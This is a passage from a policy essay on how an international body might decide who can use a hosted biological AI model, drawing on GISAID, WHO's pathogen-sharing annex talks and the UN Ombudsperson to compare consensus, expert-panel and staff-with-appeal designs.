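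GISAID restored their access within weeks. The priority it was defending ended on 5 April, only 16 days after the report appeared, when the Chinese team published its paper. GISAID had written the terms, judged the breach and decided when to end the suspension, and the scientists appear to have had no independent body to appeal to.

The journal Science reported that April that other researchers had lost access, or feared losing it, after disagreements with GISAID, and that outsiders found it hard to tell who made its decisions. In October 2025 GISAID reportedly ended the bulk feed of coronavirus data it had supplied to Nextstrain, a project that publishes family trees of viruses. Though less drastic than losing an account, losing a feed can stop a public service many people rely on. GISAID does not appear to have created an independent appeals process since the 2023 dispute.

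A rival database, Pathoplexus, opened in 2024. Its contributors can restrict how others publish on their sequences for up to a year, after which the data become open. A fixed period is much less open to dispute than a "best efforts" requirement. An AI host could copy this rule to protect the laboratories that supply its training data. It could also handle breaches of the rule separately from suspected misuse, since publishing too soon doesn't make a scientist a biosecurity risk.

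### Whether a private host removes politics

No evidence has emerged that Chinese officials asked GISAID to suspend anyone, and the dispute may simply have been over who could publish first. But China CDC is a government agency, and the market data were relevant to a politically sensitive question in Beijing. As a contributor, the agency could get its data hidden and benefit from a rule that discouraged others from publishing, without a vote or a formal objection.

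A private host also needs its contributors to keep sharing data. If GISAID had sided with Débarre's group, Chinese laboratories might have shared less with it, and so might laboratories elsewhere that feared losing credit for their work. GISAID would have had this reason not to side with the group even if nobody in China had contacted it. An AI company that relied on one country's laboratories for training data would be in a similar position.

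Keeping states out removed some politics. GISAID holds sequences from laboratories in both Taiwan and mainland China, whereas Taiwan has had trouble supplying data to WHO's flu network. Russian and American scientists can use GISAID without their governments approving each other's applications. The private system has worked better for admitting users than for disciplining them. When GISAID suspends a user, outsiders can't tell whether a contributor complained, whether that contributor was a government, or how much the complaint mattered. GISAID could have answered most of these questions by publishing its decision with reasons.

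### An annex that is a year late

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the rules on sharing pathogens to an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). The negotiators have asked for more time to finish the annex, and countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they do (WHO, 2026). The annex is meant to get samples and sequences of dangerous pathogens to scientists quickly and, in return, to give the countries that supply them a fair share of the resulting vaccines, drugs and tests.

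The negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline. The 17-page draft of 29 April contained 450 pairs of brackets, which mark wording still in dispute, according to Medicines Law & Policy's *World Health Organization Members ask for more time to solve difficult negotiations* (2026). The World Health Assembly gave them another year. Their ninth meeting ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text, although the Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, spoke of significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The negotiators plan further sessions in January, February and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the new target.

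The clearest complete version of the rules is the IGWG Bureau's *Draft Annex* (2026), which the officials who run the talks issued on 9 March. Negotiators have since reopened much of it. The draft covers four kinds of participant: laboratories in a network coordinated by WHO, databases that WHO recognises, commercial users and non-commercial users. All would have to use the material only for preventing, preparing for and responding to pandemics. That restriction could be a problem for a developer who wanted to train a general AI model on the sequences, because the developer could not guarantee that later users would keep to the same purpose.

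### Which laboratories and databases WHO would recognise

Under the March draft, WHO's secretariat would run the laboratory network and recognise databases that met the annex's conditions. Laboratories would need adequate biosafety and have to tell WHO when they passed samples on. Databases would need transparent rules and have to offer sequences free of charge. A country that found a new pathogen could choose which recognised laboratories and databases received the samples and sequences.

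Members have not agreed on how the secretariat would select laboratories. South Africa, speaking for the African region, wants national governments to oversee participating laboratories, according to Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79: PABS negotiations extended*. They write for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports the developing countries' case and has published some of the fullest accounts of the talks. National oversight would help a government track samples from its own hospitals, but it would also let the government exclude a laboratory it disliked. Under this arrangement, a laboratory in Taipei would have no recognised government to authorise it.

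Negotiators also disagree about laboratories in countries that do not join the agreement. The European Union (EU) sees little danger in sharing samples and sequences with them, because each would sign a contract with WHO. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant (2026) report in *WHO: User identification and Contracts indispensable for PABS* that some other members oppose making them WHO reference laboratories, or letting them receive samples and sequences through the system at all.

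The argument for excluding laboratories in countries outside the agreement is that a country should not benefit from a treaty whose duties it has refused. But this rule would also exclude scientists who had no say in the refusal. American laboratories would be excluded unless the United States, which has left WHO, joined the agreement. Taiwanese laboratories would probably be excluded too, even though their government might gladly accept the duties. A contract with each laboratory would be fairer, because a laboratory can promise to keep samples safe whatever its government has signed.

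### Whether users should have to identify themselves

Whether to register users has been one of the hardest questions. More than 80 developing countries want every database in the system to identify its users and have them accept an access agreement. Pakistan told the Assembly in May 2026 that anonymous access was a route to "biopiracy", in which companies profit from a country's biological resources and give nothing back. Iran wanted countries to be able to trace who had received what, and why. The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026) argues that without registration nobody could tell who had used a sequence or whether they owed anything for it.

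The EU, Norway, Japan and Switzerland are among those opposed to registration. They say it would be technically difficult, and opponents also call it a barrier to research and to automatic data transfer between databases. Their concern has some basis, because anyone can now download sequences anonymously from the three large public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan. These databases copy one another's contents every day, so requiring a login at one would achieve little unless the other two required it as well.

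On 7 and 8 July 2026 these databases, along with GISAID and Pathoplexus, answered negotiators' questions. All except GISAID suggested identifying commercial users afterwards by searching patents and regulatory documents for the identifying codes attached to each sequence, but conceded this would be hard. GISAID, which already registers its users, offered to build a "PABS Access Token". Pathoplexus was willing to support a system with or without registration. Ramakrishnan and Shashikant quote delegates who concluded that there were no technical obstacles to registration, but these delegates are anonymous and from the side that wanted it.

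GISAID's millions of sequences are good evidence that registration can work on a large scale. But the 2023 suspensions are a reason for caution, because a database operator who can identify users can also lock them out. The developing countries' proposals would be stronger if they paired registration with a right of appeal.

A summary of the June and July talks, *Pre-IGWG7 informals outcomes* (2026), raised the possibility of different registration rules for different users. A drug company might have to prove its identity, while a student might only have to click to accept basic terms. Delegates worried that companies would call themselves non-commercial.

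### Two designs and who controls them

In July the EU and the Africa Group presented rival designs for the whole system (Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO: Working group considers conceptual design of PABS system*). WHO's secretariat offered a third design, which attracted little interest.

| Question | EU's hybrid model | Africa Group's federated model |
|---|---|---|
| Where are the sequences? | In databases that WHO recognises | In databases the supplying country chooses, ideally its own, which users reach through a WHO hub |
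| Must users identify themselves? | Only at databases that require it | Yes, by registering once with the hub |
| When do users agree to share benefits? | Before access, later or not at all, depending on the route | When they register |

On the EU's green route, the recipient accepts terms of use but does not have to share benefits. On the orange route, the recipient promises to sign a benefit-sharing contract later, and on the red route it must sign the contract before getting access. Developing countries object that companies would have no reason to accept obligations if they could get what they needed on the green route.

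The federated model is much closer to a hosted AI model. Its hub would be a trusted research environment where scientists could run analyses, including complex models, on data held in several countries. They could download raw sequences only with permission from the country that supplied them. For example, a scientist in Jakarta could compare Kenyan and Brazilian viruses without receiving a copy of either country's files.

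It is less clear whether a supplying country could also keep a particular person out. In the July version, users registered once with WHO's hub, and countries controlled only downloads. By November, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, the Africa Group was describing a system that would require a manufacturer to sign two agreements, one on data access with a country or regional hub and one on benefits with WHO. If the country could refuse to sign, it could block access to its own data but not to other countries' data, much as a state that rejects a chemical weapons inspector bars that person only from its own territory.

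Such a limited veto suits a collection of separate files but not the weights of a model trained on all of them. The annex may have to deal with this problem, because in July the Africa Group asked for further work on how to treat derivatives, including synthetic products and compounds developed from shared sequences. If negotiators decided that the annex covered derivatives and that a trained model was one, any country whose data went into the model might claim a say over who used it.

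### Contracts, suspension and the advisory group

Both sides now accept that contracts have some role. At the September 2026 meeting, regional groups from Africa, Asia, the Middle East and the Caribbean asked for legal certainty, and most of them asked for standard binding contracts. The EU opposes these contracts and calls the demand "transactional" (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Indonesia replied that it was not unusual to want to know what each side had committed to. Some developed countries prefer that WHO negotiate separately with each company, which allows more flexibility but gives large companies more bargaining power.

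WHO's secretariat told negotiators that a "legally binding" contract might mean consequences within WHO's own system instead of a judgment from a national court. Those consequences would do little to deter a company that already had the sequence. The operator of a hosted model would have less need of a court because it could close the company's account.

The March draft gives most of the power over suspension to WHO's Director-General. Any country in the agreement could accuse a laboratory or database of breaking its terms. The Director-General would review the case, could consult an advisory group, and could suspend or revoke WHO's recognition.

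Under this procedure, no single government could block or order a suspension. But the draft sets no deadline and does not give the accused laboratory a right to a hearing or an appeal. A Director-General who has to work with every member might find it easier to leave an awkward complaint undecided, as WHO's staff left some of Taiwan's requests unanswered.

Individual users would have even less protection. The draft only requires databases to warn them that breaking the terms may lead to denial, suspension or termination of access. It doesn't say who would decide, so each database could presumably set its own procedure, as GISAID does. A database that allowed anonymous downloads could not reliably suspend anyone, because it would not know who its users were.

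The PABS Advisory Group would advise on how the system was working. Under the March draft, the treaty's members would approve the group's terms of reference at their first conference, and the group would follow WHO's rules for expert committees. Those rules have the Director-General appoint experts, who serve in a personal capacity. This avoids a vote on each expert, the step the United States used to empty the WTO's appeals body. One state could still delay the group's start if the conference had to approve the terms of reference by consensus.

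The group would send its reports to the conference through the Director-General. This might be a formality, but it would be awkward if the group wanted to criticise how the Director-General had handled a suspension. Reporting directly to the conference would make the group more independent of WHO's staff, though it would also bring its experts closer to governments. Member states discussed the group's make-up and reporting lines in September without reaching consensus, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO: WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.

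An AI host could let its experts publish their advice when they sent it to the director. The director would still decide, but would have to explain any departure from the advice.

### Which disagreements a hosted model would inherit

Negotiators have spent much of their time on the annex discussing vaccines and money. The Pandemic Agreement asks manufacturers to make 20% of their production available to WHO in a pandemic, half of it as a donation. Members still have to decide how this would work, what companies would have to provide in smaller emergencies, how much companies would pay each year, and when companies should license production to factories in poorer countries. A body that only decided who could query a model would not need to settle any of these questions.

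In *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, Love (2026) argues that access to a pathogen gives countries little leverage over companies, because the same virus or sequence is usually available elsewhere. He would impose benefit-sharing obligations when a company seeks approval to sell its product. His argument is persuasive for sequences, but a hosted model might exist on only one server. If a drug company could not get comparable predictions elsewhere, governments would have a strong incentive to make cheap vaccines a condition of access.

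Countries that supplied training data would also expect something in return, even if no one made a vaccine with the model. Under the March draft, non-commercial users would involve scientists from the laboratories that supplied the material and try to include them as co-authors. An AI host could instead offer free accounts, computing time and training. These are cheaper and easier to deliver than a share of vaccine production, so this part of the bargain should be easier to negotiate than it has been at WHO.

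The dispute over registration would mostly disappear for the riskiest models. Hardly anyone would argue for anonymous use of a tool that predicts how to make a virus more transmissible, and the operator would need to know who was sending suspicious requests. Countries could still disagree about who else could see the records. The Central African Republic told the Assembly that countries supplying pathogens have a right to know who uses them and why. If an AI host accepted that principle for its training data, China could learn which Taiwanese scientists were using the model and what they were working on, and could more easily obstruct their applications. The host could instead publish how many people used each country's data and for what general purposes, without naming them.

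The arguments over laboratories in countries outside the treaty, national authorisation and the power to suspend would also apply to a hosted model, because none of them depends on vaccines. They would probably be sharper, because a scientist refused an account on the only server that runs the model could not use it elsewhere. Scientists excluded by the annex, by contrast, could often find a sequence in another database, and the United States is already arranging separate deals on pathogen data with some African governments.

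## The cases compared, and four applications decided under different rules

In each case so far, somebody could approve or refuse, somebody could block, and a default applied if nobody acted.

| Case | Who decides | If nobody decides | Who can block | What they judge | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention working group | All members, by consensus | No new bodies | Any member | Rules | Almost four years | No agreement by August 2026 |
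| WTO appeal judges | All members, by consensus | The seat stays empty | Any member | Persons | Deadlock since 2017 | No judges since late 2020 |
| Taiwan at the World Health Assembly | Members, by majority | Taiwan stays out | A majority | A territory | Ten years | Exclusion |
| Taiwanese experts at WHO meetings | WHO staff, after consulting China | The expert stays out | China, in practice | Persons | Five weeks' notice or more | Invitations to 57 of 187 meetings, 2009–2019 |
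| Smallpox research | WHO staff, on a committee's advice | No experiment | Apparently no single member | Projects | Weeks for one amendment | No recorded refusal in 2018 or 2021 |
| Chemical weapons inspectors | Each state, for its own territory | The inspector counts as accepted | The state, on its own territory | Persons | 30 days | A rejection applies in one state only |
| Nuclear inspectors in Iran | The IAEA, with Iran's consent | No designation | Iran | Persons | Immediate withdrawal | Loss of about a third of the most experienced group |
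| Wuhan study team | WHO and China jointly | No team | China | Persons | Eight months to arrival | A visit without full patient records |
| Russian institutes at CERN | Member states, apparently by two-thirds | Cooperation renews | Eight of 23 members | Institutions | 1,010 days | Removal, except for Dubna |
| Experiments at SESAME | Managers, on a panel's advice | No time on the machine | No government, formally | Projects | Months | Still open, with Iran and Israel as members |
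| NIH's human data | A US agency | The bar stays | The United States | Institutions, by location | Two days | Exclusion of six countries |
| China's human genetic data | Chinese officials | Data under review stay in China | China | Data and foreign partners | Varies | Sharing only after a report or review |
| GISAID accounts | The operator | The suspension continues | No government, formally | Persons | Days to suspend, weeks to restore | Access back, but no independent appeal |
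| Pandemic agreement annex | WHO members, usually by consensus | No annex | Any determined group, in practice | Rules | Since July 2025 | Unfinished |

The result usually matched the default where governments disagreed most. CERN's removal of Russian institutes is the main exception. Smallpox research and SESAME's experiments proceeded steadily because experts and staff handled individual requests. But leaving decisions to staff did not help Taiwan's experts much, since the staff consulted Beijing.

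Decisions were fastest when a single authority could act without anyone's agreement, but the people affected had little chance to respond. Reviewing people individually did not keep politics out, because Iran rejected individual inspectors over their governments' actions. A single state's veto can be tolerable if it applies only on that state's territory, as with chemical inspectors.

These patterns are suggestive at best. Disputes leave more of a public record than quiet approvals, so obstruction probably looks more common here than it is. The two smoothest cases also had unusual advantages. The smallpox committee has only two applicants, each able to retaliate against the other, and SESAME requires its users to publish their results.

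### Three designs

An international body could decide who uses a hosted model in one of these ways:

- Design A: the member states decide each case by consensus, whether to admit a researcher or to remove one.
- Design B: the states adopt criteria, and a panel of experts serving in a personal capacity decides each case by a two-thirds vote.
- Design C: the operator's staff decide under published criteria and can suspend a user at once for a fixed period. An independent panel hears appeals. States can overturn a result only unanimously, by reverse consensus.

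To compare the cases, suppose the host has 190 members, including the United States and China. Under A, the members meet twice a year to consider applications. Under B, the panel has twelve experts, needs eight votes and meets monthly. Under C, the founding agreement contains the criteria, staff answer applications within 30 days, and the panel decides appeals within another 60. A suspension lasts 14 days. All these figures are assumptions.

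### A precedent for design C at the United Nations

The UN Security Council keeps a list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaida and Islamic State. States must freeze the assets of those listed and stop them from travelling. A committee of the Council's 15 members manages the list by consensus, so one member could in principle keep a name on it forever. To prevent this, the Council created an Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests for removal.

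The UN Security Council (2024) set the current procedure. The Ombudsperson spends four months gathering information from governments and two months in dialogue with the petitioner, and can extend each period by up to two months. The committee then discusses the Ombudsperson's report. If the report recommends removal, reverse consensus applies, so the sanctions on that person end 60 days after the discussion unless all 15 members agree to keep them.

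The rule has an exception. If the members disagree, any one of them can have the case sent to the full Council, which is supposed to decide within 60 days, and the sanctions stay in force until it does. Five countries have a veto there, so one of them could probably still keep a name on the list. According to the United Nations, however, the committee had never overturned a recommendation as of early 2024.

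Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia, became Ombudsperson in 2022. *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson* (Malanjum, 2024) reports that the process had by then produced 102 decisions, 71 granting removal and 31 refusing it. The same governments have done less well at adding names, which they do by ordinary consensus. In late 2024 the committee's chair, Francesca Maria Gatt of Malta, said there had been "limited progress" on new listings, according to the United Nations.

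This is good evidence that rivals will accept reverse consensus in individual cases, even on a security question, but it is weaker evidence about AI users. Few governments care enough about an ageing suspect to start a dispute over him, whereas a researcher at a rival's leading university might matter a great deal. The procedure is also slow. The two cases that the committee decided in mid-2024 had taken 13 and 14 months, which would be far too long for a virologist working on an outbreak. An AI host could decide faster because it would already hold the main evidence in its application files and logs.

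### Four applicants

Nobody has used these designs to host a biological model, so every outcome below is an inference. The inferences about design A have the most support from past cases.

| Applicant | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologist in Taipei | Stays out because China objects, with a first answer within six months | Gets in within two months if the criteria accept her university | Gets in within 30 days on the same condition, or 90 if she has to appeal |
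| Vaccine researcher at a Chinese university that Washington links to the military | Stays out because the United States objects, with a first answer within six months | Uncertain, and takes two months or more | Probably gets limited access within 90 days, unless Washington stops the supplier |
| Microbiologist in Tehran | Stays out because a rival objects, with a first answer within six months | Probably gets approval within two months, but sanctions may stop her from using it | Probably gets approval within 30 days, with the same problem |
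| User whose queries suggest misuse | Keeps her account because her government objects to closing it | Probably loses it, but after up to a month | Loses access within hours, and the panel reviews this within 14 days |

The virologist in Taipei has almost no chance under A. Under B and C, she could still be ineligible if the criteria accept only institutions in member states. Large majorities have backed China at the World Health Assembly, so this is a real risk wherever a majority or two-thirds vote can adopt the criteria.

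With neutral criteria, C would protect her better than B. China could not overturn her admission unless Paraguay, Palau and Taiwan's other allies joined in, and they would have no reason to. If staff left her application unanswered, the host should treat the missed deadline as a refusal that she can appeal. She would file the appeal herself. The UN's rules go further and forbid governments from filing petitions on anyone's behalf, a ban that would suit an applicant whose government the host does not recognise.

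The researcher in China wants to design a flu vaccine, but her university is on the US Commerce Department's Entity List. A university's military links are weak evidence about a particular laboratory, so a panel under B would need to know who funds her work, who sees the results, and whether a safety committee can stop it. Eight of twelve experts might well be satisfied. The panel might also split along political lines, and the US government may have evidence that it won't share with the panel. Staff under C could compromise by approving routine vaccine predictions and blocking the potentially most harmful queries.

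Feldman and colleagues concede that a well-resourced state could set up front institutions to get past their checks. If China's military wanted the model, it could presumably apply through an institute with a clean record. Refusing everyone at a listed university would therefore punish the vaccine researcher and offer little protection. B and C have the same problem because both rely on checking institutions, so monitoring what users ask for is more important than deciding where they may work.

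Even if the host approved her, Washington might still stop an American supplier from serving her.

The microbiologist in Tehran studies Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever, a dangerous viral disease that circulates in Iran, and is not on any sanctions list. Under B or C she could get approval on the merits of her project and then find that no bank will transfer her fee or that the host's cloud provider won't serve Iran. Free accounts and host-owned computers would remove some of these obstacles. She may also hesitate to apply. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees said that some scientists fear giving their names because their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation.

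The host could ask governments that impose sanctions for a standing exemption, perhaps modeled on the rules for the Security Council's terrorism list. Under those rules, a state that wants to release frozen money for someone's food or rent notifies the Council's sanctions committee and may go ahead unless the committee refuses within three working days. The committee has to approve any release for extraordinary expenses. The US government might accept a similar notice period for low-risk queries from Iran, but it would be much less likely to accept one for queries about making a virus more transmissible.

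### Suspending a user in an emergency

The outcome of the fourth case depends on speed. Suppose the host admitted a researcher to study mitochondrial genomes, the small sets of genes found outside the cell nucleus. At night, she starts requesting thousands of variants of a flu virus's surface protein. Her government says she has changed projects and accuses the host of harassment.

Under Design A, her government can keep the account open by objecting to its closure. Under Design B, the panel can close it, but not before its next meeting. At 1,000 queries a day, she could send 30,000 in a month. Design B therefore needs an emergency power to close accounts between meetings.

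Feldman and colleagues want a person to review the evidence before a host suspends anyone, because an alarm can be wrong. For example, someone developing a flu vaccine has good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. Under their proposal, the host could still freeze a suspicious output while it investigates. Design C could combine human review with an immediate freeze by having software hold back flagged answers within seconds and a trained staff member decide within hours whether to suspend the account. The appeal panel would then decide within 14 days whether the suspension should stand.

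If the panel misses its deadline, the Security Council's two rules for frozen money suggest that the user could regain access for ordinary queries automatically but would need a positive decision to regain it for hazardous ones. Without such a default, staff could keep her out by delaying. They could also abuse a fixed suspension period by starting a new one the day after the last expired, so a second suspension should require new evidence.

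Her government could send the panel information, such as confirmation of her new project, but could not end the suspension. If the panel cleared her, the host should restore full access and tell her and anyone it had warned that the suspicion was mistaken.

### Governments can put pressure on experts

Neither B nor C removes politics if governments can influence the experts. In his 2024 report, Malanjum reminded states that they should not try to "influence or coax" him towards an outcome. He did not accuse anyone of doing so, but the reminder suggests that someone had tried.

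A two-thirds rule gives good protection against scattered objections and rather poor protection against organised ones. Suppose that each of B's twelve experts has a 10% chance of voting against a sound application, independently of the others. A panel that needed consensus would admit only 28% of such applicants (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28). With eight votes enough, it would admit more than 99%. Now suppose that allied governments control four of the experts, who always vote against applicants from a rival state. The other eight must all vote in favour:

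0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

The panel would then refuse 57% of sound applicants from that state, even though two-thirds of its members were independent. A fifth seat would let the alliance refuse all of these applicants.

The host could draw each panel at random from a larger pool. With 60 experts in the pool, the same four would all sit on the panel in only about one case in 1,000. A purely random panel might lack anyone who understood the virus, so the host would have to draw separately from each speciality, which gives a government fewer people to influence. The host could also keep the names secret until the panel had decided. Design C has an advantage here because most cases never reach the panel, but its staff can also be pressured, especially if they hope to work for their own governments later.

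### Governments can block appointments and let mandates expire

A government that cannot influence a panel may be able to keep it empty by blocking appointments. The Security Council has trouble filling even the posts that go to its own members. In August 2026 it still had not agreed who would chair its committees that year, according to *What's In Blue* (2026), a briefing by the independent research group Security Council Report. The group's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) says the delay has significantly strained the committees' work.

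Mandates with an end date are even easier to attack. A UN panel of experts had investigated evasion of the sanctions on North Korea since 2009. NK News's *50 nations stress need for North Korea sanctions monitoring* (2024) reported that the panel disbanded in 2024 after Russia vetoed an extension. The mandate expired without a renewal, so Russia did not have to discredit the experts or persuade anyone else to remove them. The Ombudsperson is the best precedent for design C, but that mandate also has an end date, in June 2027, and one permanent member could block its renewal.

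An AI host's panel should therefore have a permanent mandate and the protections against empty seats that the WTO's appeals body lacked. If a named official filled vacancies, as the UN Secretary-General appoints the Ombudsperson, governments would probably compete over who that official was.

Money is another weak point. Malanjum wrote that the UN's shortage of cash was delaying translations and making it hard to arrange interviews with petitioners. He also complained that his office still lacked full autonomy from the UN's staff. If the members of an AI host approved its budget by consensus every year, one government could stop the appeals by blocking the budget, without changing the rules. Funding the panel several years in advance would make this harder.

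### Intelligence that a government will not share

The United States might have an intercepted message showing that a laboratory works for the Chinese military, but would refuse to show it to a panel with Chinese and Russian members. If the panel ignores a US warning based on the message, it may admit someone dangerous. If it accepts such warnings without seeing the evidence, any government can exclude any applicant by claiming to have secret intelligence.

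The Ombudsperson's office partly addresses this problem through agreements or arrangements for access to classified information, of which it had signed 22 by September 2024. The Ombudsperson can use material that a state has shared in confidence to reach a recommendation, but may not reveal it without that state's written consent. The petitioner receives a version of the report from which the committee has removed sensitive details.

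Under C, an AI host could appoint one or two reviewers most governments trusted, perhaps retired judges from countries outside the main rivalries. They would examine the secret material and tell the appeal panel how reliable it seemed and which decision it supported. The researcher would get a summary specific enough for her to answer, for example that her laboratory had shared results with a particular military institute in 2025. If the government would not permit even a summary like this, the host could still use the warning to watch her account more closely, but not to refuse her access.

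Some states would refuse to share anything on these terms. Seven states did not respond to the Ombudsperson in the two cases he completed between March and September 2024. A panel can still decide on the evidence it has when a state doesn't respond, but it will sometimes be wrong as a result. A summary can also be too vague to answer, or the source may be lying. Design C makes the use of secret evidence less arbitrary, but still less fair than an open trial.

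### Excluded states may build their own model

A state whose scientists cannot use the shared model has more reason to build its own, and the host will never see the queries sent to that model. This is a strong argument against design A, under which any rivalry among the members leads to exclusions. It also gives the host a reason to offer partial access in doubtful cases, because even limited use produces logs.

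But a government that wants a model for weapons would build it secretly whether or not its civilian scientists had accounts elsewhere. Admitting the vaccine researcher in China may discourage her university from building a substitute, but would do much less to discourage an army.

How much the host can achieve also depends on how far its model is ahead of those anyone can download. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that open models bypass their controls entirely. If an open model is nearly as good, a state loses little when the host refuses it access, and the refusal provides little protection. If the hosted model is far ahead, excluded governments will badly want to build their own but will find it harder to do so. The host would need to test its model regularly against open ones and relax its checks as the open models caught up.

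### An operator without political backing

Governments could fairly ask who gave the operator the right to decide. If its staff admitted someone who then caused an outbreak, no minister or parliament would have approved the decision. If the operator refused too many people from poor countries, its legitimacy would suffer just as seriously, for a different reason.

The Ombudsperson can act against the wishes of powerful states because those states agreed to the procedure beforehand. Design C would need the same kind of consent. States would have to adopt the criteria and the appeal rules, pay for the host, and promise to investigate misuse at home. They could still change the criteria for everyone, preferably by a two-thirds vote, but not for one person. Staff would publish how many people they had admitted, refused and suspended, with reasons that did not identify anyone.

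Reverse consensus still leaves too little room to correct a mistake in an urgent case. It would be better to let a quarter of the members send a case to a second, newly drawn panel, with the user's most hazardous queries blocked in the meantime. Sending the case to a political body instead, as the UN's procedure allows, would bring back the veto. A group of rivals could also overuse the power to send cases to a second panel, so members should be able to do this only once per case, within a fixed time.

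Design B would probably be easier for governments to accept, because they are used to expert committees and would have more influence over who sat on them. It could also work tolerably well if it adopted Design C's emergency suspension and appeals. The two designs would then differ only in who handles ordinary applications. A monthly panel could reasonably review a few dozen high-risk projects a year but would struggle with thousands of users, for whom staff applying clear criteria would be more practical.

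### Several hosts with shared criteria

States could also set up several regional hosts, each running its own copy of the model under common criteria. A political refusal by one host would then do less damage. If a host in Geneva gave in to Chinese pressure, the virologist in Taipei could apply to one in Tokyo. Regional hosts might also understand local institutions better, which would help scientists whose universities are little known abroad.

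Users rejected by stricter hosts, whether for good or bad reasons, would probably seek out the most lenient one. Suppose each of five hosts has a 5% chance of wrongly admitting a particular dangerous applicant. If she applies to all five and their errors are independent, her chance of getting in somewhere is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%. Hosts might also compete for users. Feldman and colleagues warn that platforms may hesitate to remove people when competitors are ready to take them.

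The proposed remedy, a shared exclusion list, creates the opposite problem. If an exclusion by any one host binds all five, and each host has a 5% chance of excluding an innocent user, that user also has about a 23% chance of losing access everywhere. The list would let a government that controlled one host shut out its rival's scientists worldwide, which is roughly what design A does.

The hosts could avoid the worst of both by sharing information about applications while making only some decisions binding on one another. Every host would see that someone had applied elsewhere and, if the first host had refused her, its reasons. Each would make its own decision, but would have to explain in writing why it had admitted a person whom another host considered dangerous. An emergency suspension would apply at every host for 14 days. A permanent exclusion would apply everywhere only after a common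 appeal panel had confirmed misuse. Other hosts would not be bound by a refusal made because the applicant's government lacked recognition or because another member had put her employer on a list.

The hosts would also need common tests. An outside auditor could send each host the same invented applications and compare the decisions, which would reveal a lenient host before a real user exploited it. Paying the hosts from a shared budget, regardless of how many users they have, would reduce the temptation to admit people for their fees.

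Even so, five hosts would need five sets of computers and staff, and Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected even one platform to be expensive to set up and maintain. Someone could also steal the weights from any of the five. For the most hazardous model, two or three hosts in countries with different allies might be a sensible limit. Their governments could not easily all block the same researcher, and there would be fewer copies to protect.
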